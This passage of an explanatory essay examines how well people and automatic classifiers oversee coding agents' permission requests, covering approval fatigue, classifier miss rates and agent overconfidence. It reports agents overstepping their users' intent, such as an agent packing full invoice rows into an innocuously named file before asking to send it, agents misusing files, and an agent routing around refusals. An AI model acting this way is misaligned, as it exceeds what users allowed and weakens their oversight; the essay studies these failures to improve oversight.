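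The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations too. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the beginning but been slow to find the setting. The figures also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication five months later had to average about five a day. The most experienced users in the graph were therefore very heavy users, who may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would remove this second problem.

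Among Anthropic employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These employees gave the agent more freedom as its results improved. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and people who work at Anthropic probably know the agent's weaknesses better than most users do.

According to OpenAI figures in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the share of individual Codex users who had delegated a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 went beyond the sandbox. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four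 of the seven and stopped to ask a person only three times.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Several 2026 experiments came closer than the PTIME and CALO studies to comparing how much people rely on an agent with how reliable it is, because they included requests that a careful person should refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people catch dangerous permission requests. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

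The testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Even so, careful reviewers would probably have caught the command more often. Fatigue might explain the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, but about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

The classifier's 89% doesn't measure its reliability in general either. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the remaining 11% would still have gone through. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

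People also approve harmful actions because the agent's request for approval leaves out what they need to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the full rows.

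They had 80 volunteers judge twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
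| The same facts, with relevant steps linked to their effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the short description, people approved 73% of requests, although only half were safe. With the linked version they approved 55%, but they still let through 29 of 120 unsafe requests and refused 17 of 120 safe ones. The advantage of the linked version over the plain log could be due to chance. The larger difference between the short description and the two fullest versions suggests that information matters a good deal, at least to people who know their job is to review requests.

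*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, and those who saw only the actions an automatic reviewer referred to them blocked 53.9%. A third group, who first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, blocked only about 40%.

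Of the 140 rules people gave the agent, 114 required it to ask each time, and people then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions it asked about. But some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a user may welcome an action that is outside the task. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight. In every group, at least 84% of the people asked approved it.

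Evidence from real work is less direct. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, developers kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote almost everything, and 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Yet an automatic scan found about 3.2 times as many new security weaknesses per line in the code the agent had written almost alone. Higher acceptance therefore did not mean safer code, though the two kinds of session may have involved different projects.

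### Whether agents know when to stop

Agents usually overestimate their own reliability, so they may not ask for help when they need it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found that some agents predicted a success rate of 77% but succeeded at 22% of tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances on computer tasks before starting. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points.

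Errors of this size matter when an agent uses its confidence to decide whether to act. In the example based on Horvitz's rule, acting was better than asking above a probability of 0.85. An agent that estimates 0.90 when the true probability is 0.75 will therefore act, even though acting has an expected value of 2.5 and asking has an expected value of 4.5. If the error were the same for every task, a developer could correct it by subtracting 15 points from each estimate. That would not help if the agent gave similar estimates for the tasks it completed and the tasks it failed.

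How a developer asks for the estimate also affects it. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by telling agents to look for bugs in the work. The estimates agents made before starting also tended to separate successes from failures better than those from an ordinary review afterwards, even though the agents had less information. The difference was not always statistically significant.

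*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that it will eventually complete the task. Even a perfect estimate of that probability would not show whether the user wanted the action. An agent may correctly predict that it can move a database to a new format but wrongly assume that its user wanted the live database moved. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved earlier for consent to that particular action.

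Asking the user could resolve such doubts, and current models are fairly good at it when told to ask. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models incomplete requests based on 100 real freelance software jobs and told them to question a simulated client before building anything. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. Astra's finished software passed every test on 67 of the 100 jobs and Fable's on 60, so understanding the client was not the only difficulty.

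An agent may know how to ask a question but not notice when one is needed. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification in ordinary coding sessions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These findings are compatible because interruptions are also rare. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To find out whether agents ask when they need to, researchers would have to identify the ambiguous instructions in real sessions and count how many led to a question.

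### Learned trust or fatigue

People could be approving agents' requests more automatically because they have learned where the agent is reliable, or because they are tired of being asked. Participants in Salerno and colleagues' survey reported both. About 32% said they stepped back after an agent had performed reliably, and 34% of those asked about permission requests said they had become less careful with them over time. One interviewee said the requests had all been similar and added, "So after that, I stopped caring". Another stopped reading them when a deadline was three hours away.

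Users approve 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic treats as a sign that many click without thinking. But if nearly all requests are harmless, careful and careless people will have almost the same approval rate. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is better evidence of how much attention they pay. They clearly do make choices when a choice seems worth making, though plans may also contain more to object to.

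Users' settings suggest fatigue with permission prompts, or at least impatience. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

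Some automatic approval results from a product's settings rather than from trust or fatigue. In *Run mode not respected*, a 2026 thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user complained that approving one command had changed how the agent handled all later ones. A reply for the company confirmed that a box enabling automatic review was already ticked. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default, so its share of automatically approved sessions will be a poorer measure of what users have chosen.

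Developers could distinguish the explanations by following individual users and recording what they stop checking.

| What to observe | If users have learned | If users are tired |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests they stop reading | Those that have seldom gone wrong for them | Those that appear most often |
| What happens after a break | Little change | They read more carefully again |
| What happens when a new kind of task begins | They check more until the agent proves reliable | They check as little as before |

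Anthropic's study cannot show whether the 50 earlier requests affected people by tiring them or by teaching them that requests are usually harmless, because a long run of harmless requests does both. An experiment could separate these effects by varying the number of requests while keeping the agent's error rate the same, then varying the error rate while keeping the number the same. With users' consent, researchers could also plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests in people's own projects over several months.

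Ignoring requests may even be sensible. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers spent 16.3 seconds on a short description, so Ana would need about four and a half hours to read all 1,000 at that pace. The reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests. At that rate, she would spend about ten hours reading for each dangerous action she stopped. That is too long if the worst outcome is a lost draft, but worthwhile if the action would delete her company's customer records. How much she relies on the agent could therefore match its average reliability and still be badly wrong for the few actions that matter most.

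### What an approval is evidence of

An agent that learns from approvals needs a way to tell whether the user read the request. Suppose Ana's agent asks to share a draft with her manager and initially assigns a 50% probability to her wanting drafts shared. Of the requests like this that she reads, she approves 95% of those she wants and 10% of those she doesn't. She approves every request she doesn't read.

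| How often Ana reads requests | Chance she wants drafts shared, after an approval | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 5% |
| Half the time | 64% | 5% |
| 15% of the time | 53% | 5% |

If Ana reads only 15% of requests, an approval gives the agent almost no information. A refusal is equally informative in every row, because she refuses only after reading. After two approvals, an agent that assumed she always read would be 99% sure, but the correct figure in the last row is 57%. Ten approvals would raise the correct figure to 80% only if she had an independent 15% chance of reading each request. If she had stopped reading this kind of request, ten approvals would add no information.

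An agent that learned from requests users approved without reading would make a worse mistake than the MIT meeting agent did with accepted suggestions, because the meeting agent's users had at least seen what they were accepting. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that someone wants the same decision made for them in future. This is a problem for several proposed systems they describe, which use people's past permission decisions to learn when to ask and what to allow.

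Approvals can be misleading evidence of what people prefer even when they read the requests. In Yan's experiment, outcomes matched the preferences participants had stated beforehand only about 75% of the time, even when participants decided every action themselves. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or approved things they would rather have refused. An approval can also apply only to the current task, so someone who lets an agent delete one old file hasn't agreed to let it delete others.

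A learning agent should therefore record how each approval came about. It should learn nothing about the user's wishes from actions that a classifier or a default setting approved, and little from a request the user answered in half a second. A longer pause is better evidence, though the user may have been away from the screen. The agent should also be cautious about learning from standing rules. Anthropic explains that many Claude Code users wrote rules for convenience that were broad enough to let the agent run any code. Auto mode sets these rules aside because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

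Refusals deserve more weight, but the agent has to find out what the user was refusing. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. If Ana refuses to let an agent send a draft to her manager, she may object to the draft, the timing or the manager seeing it at all. Posting the draft in a folder her manager can open would be reasonable only if she objected to the draft and it had since been corrected, or if she objected to the timing and the right time had come. If she didn't want her manager to see it at all, posting it there would do exactly what she had tried to prevent.
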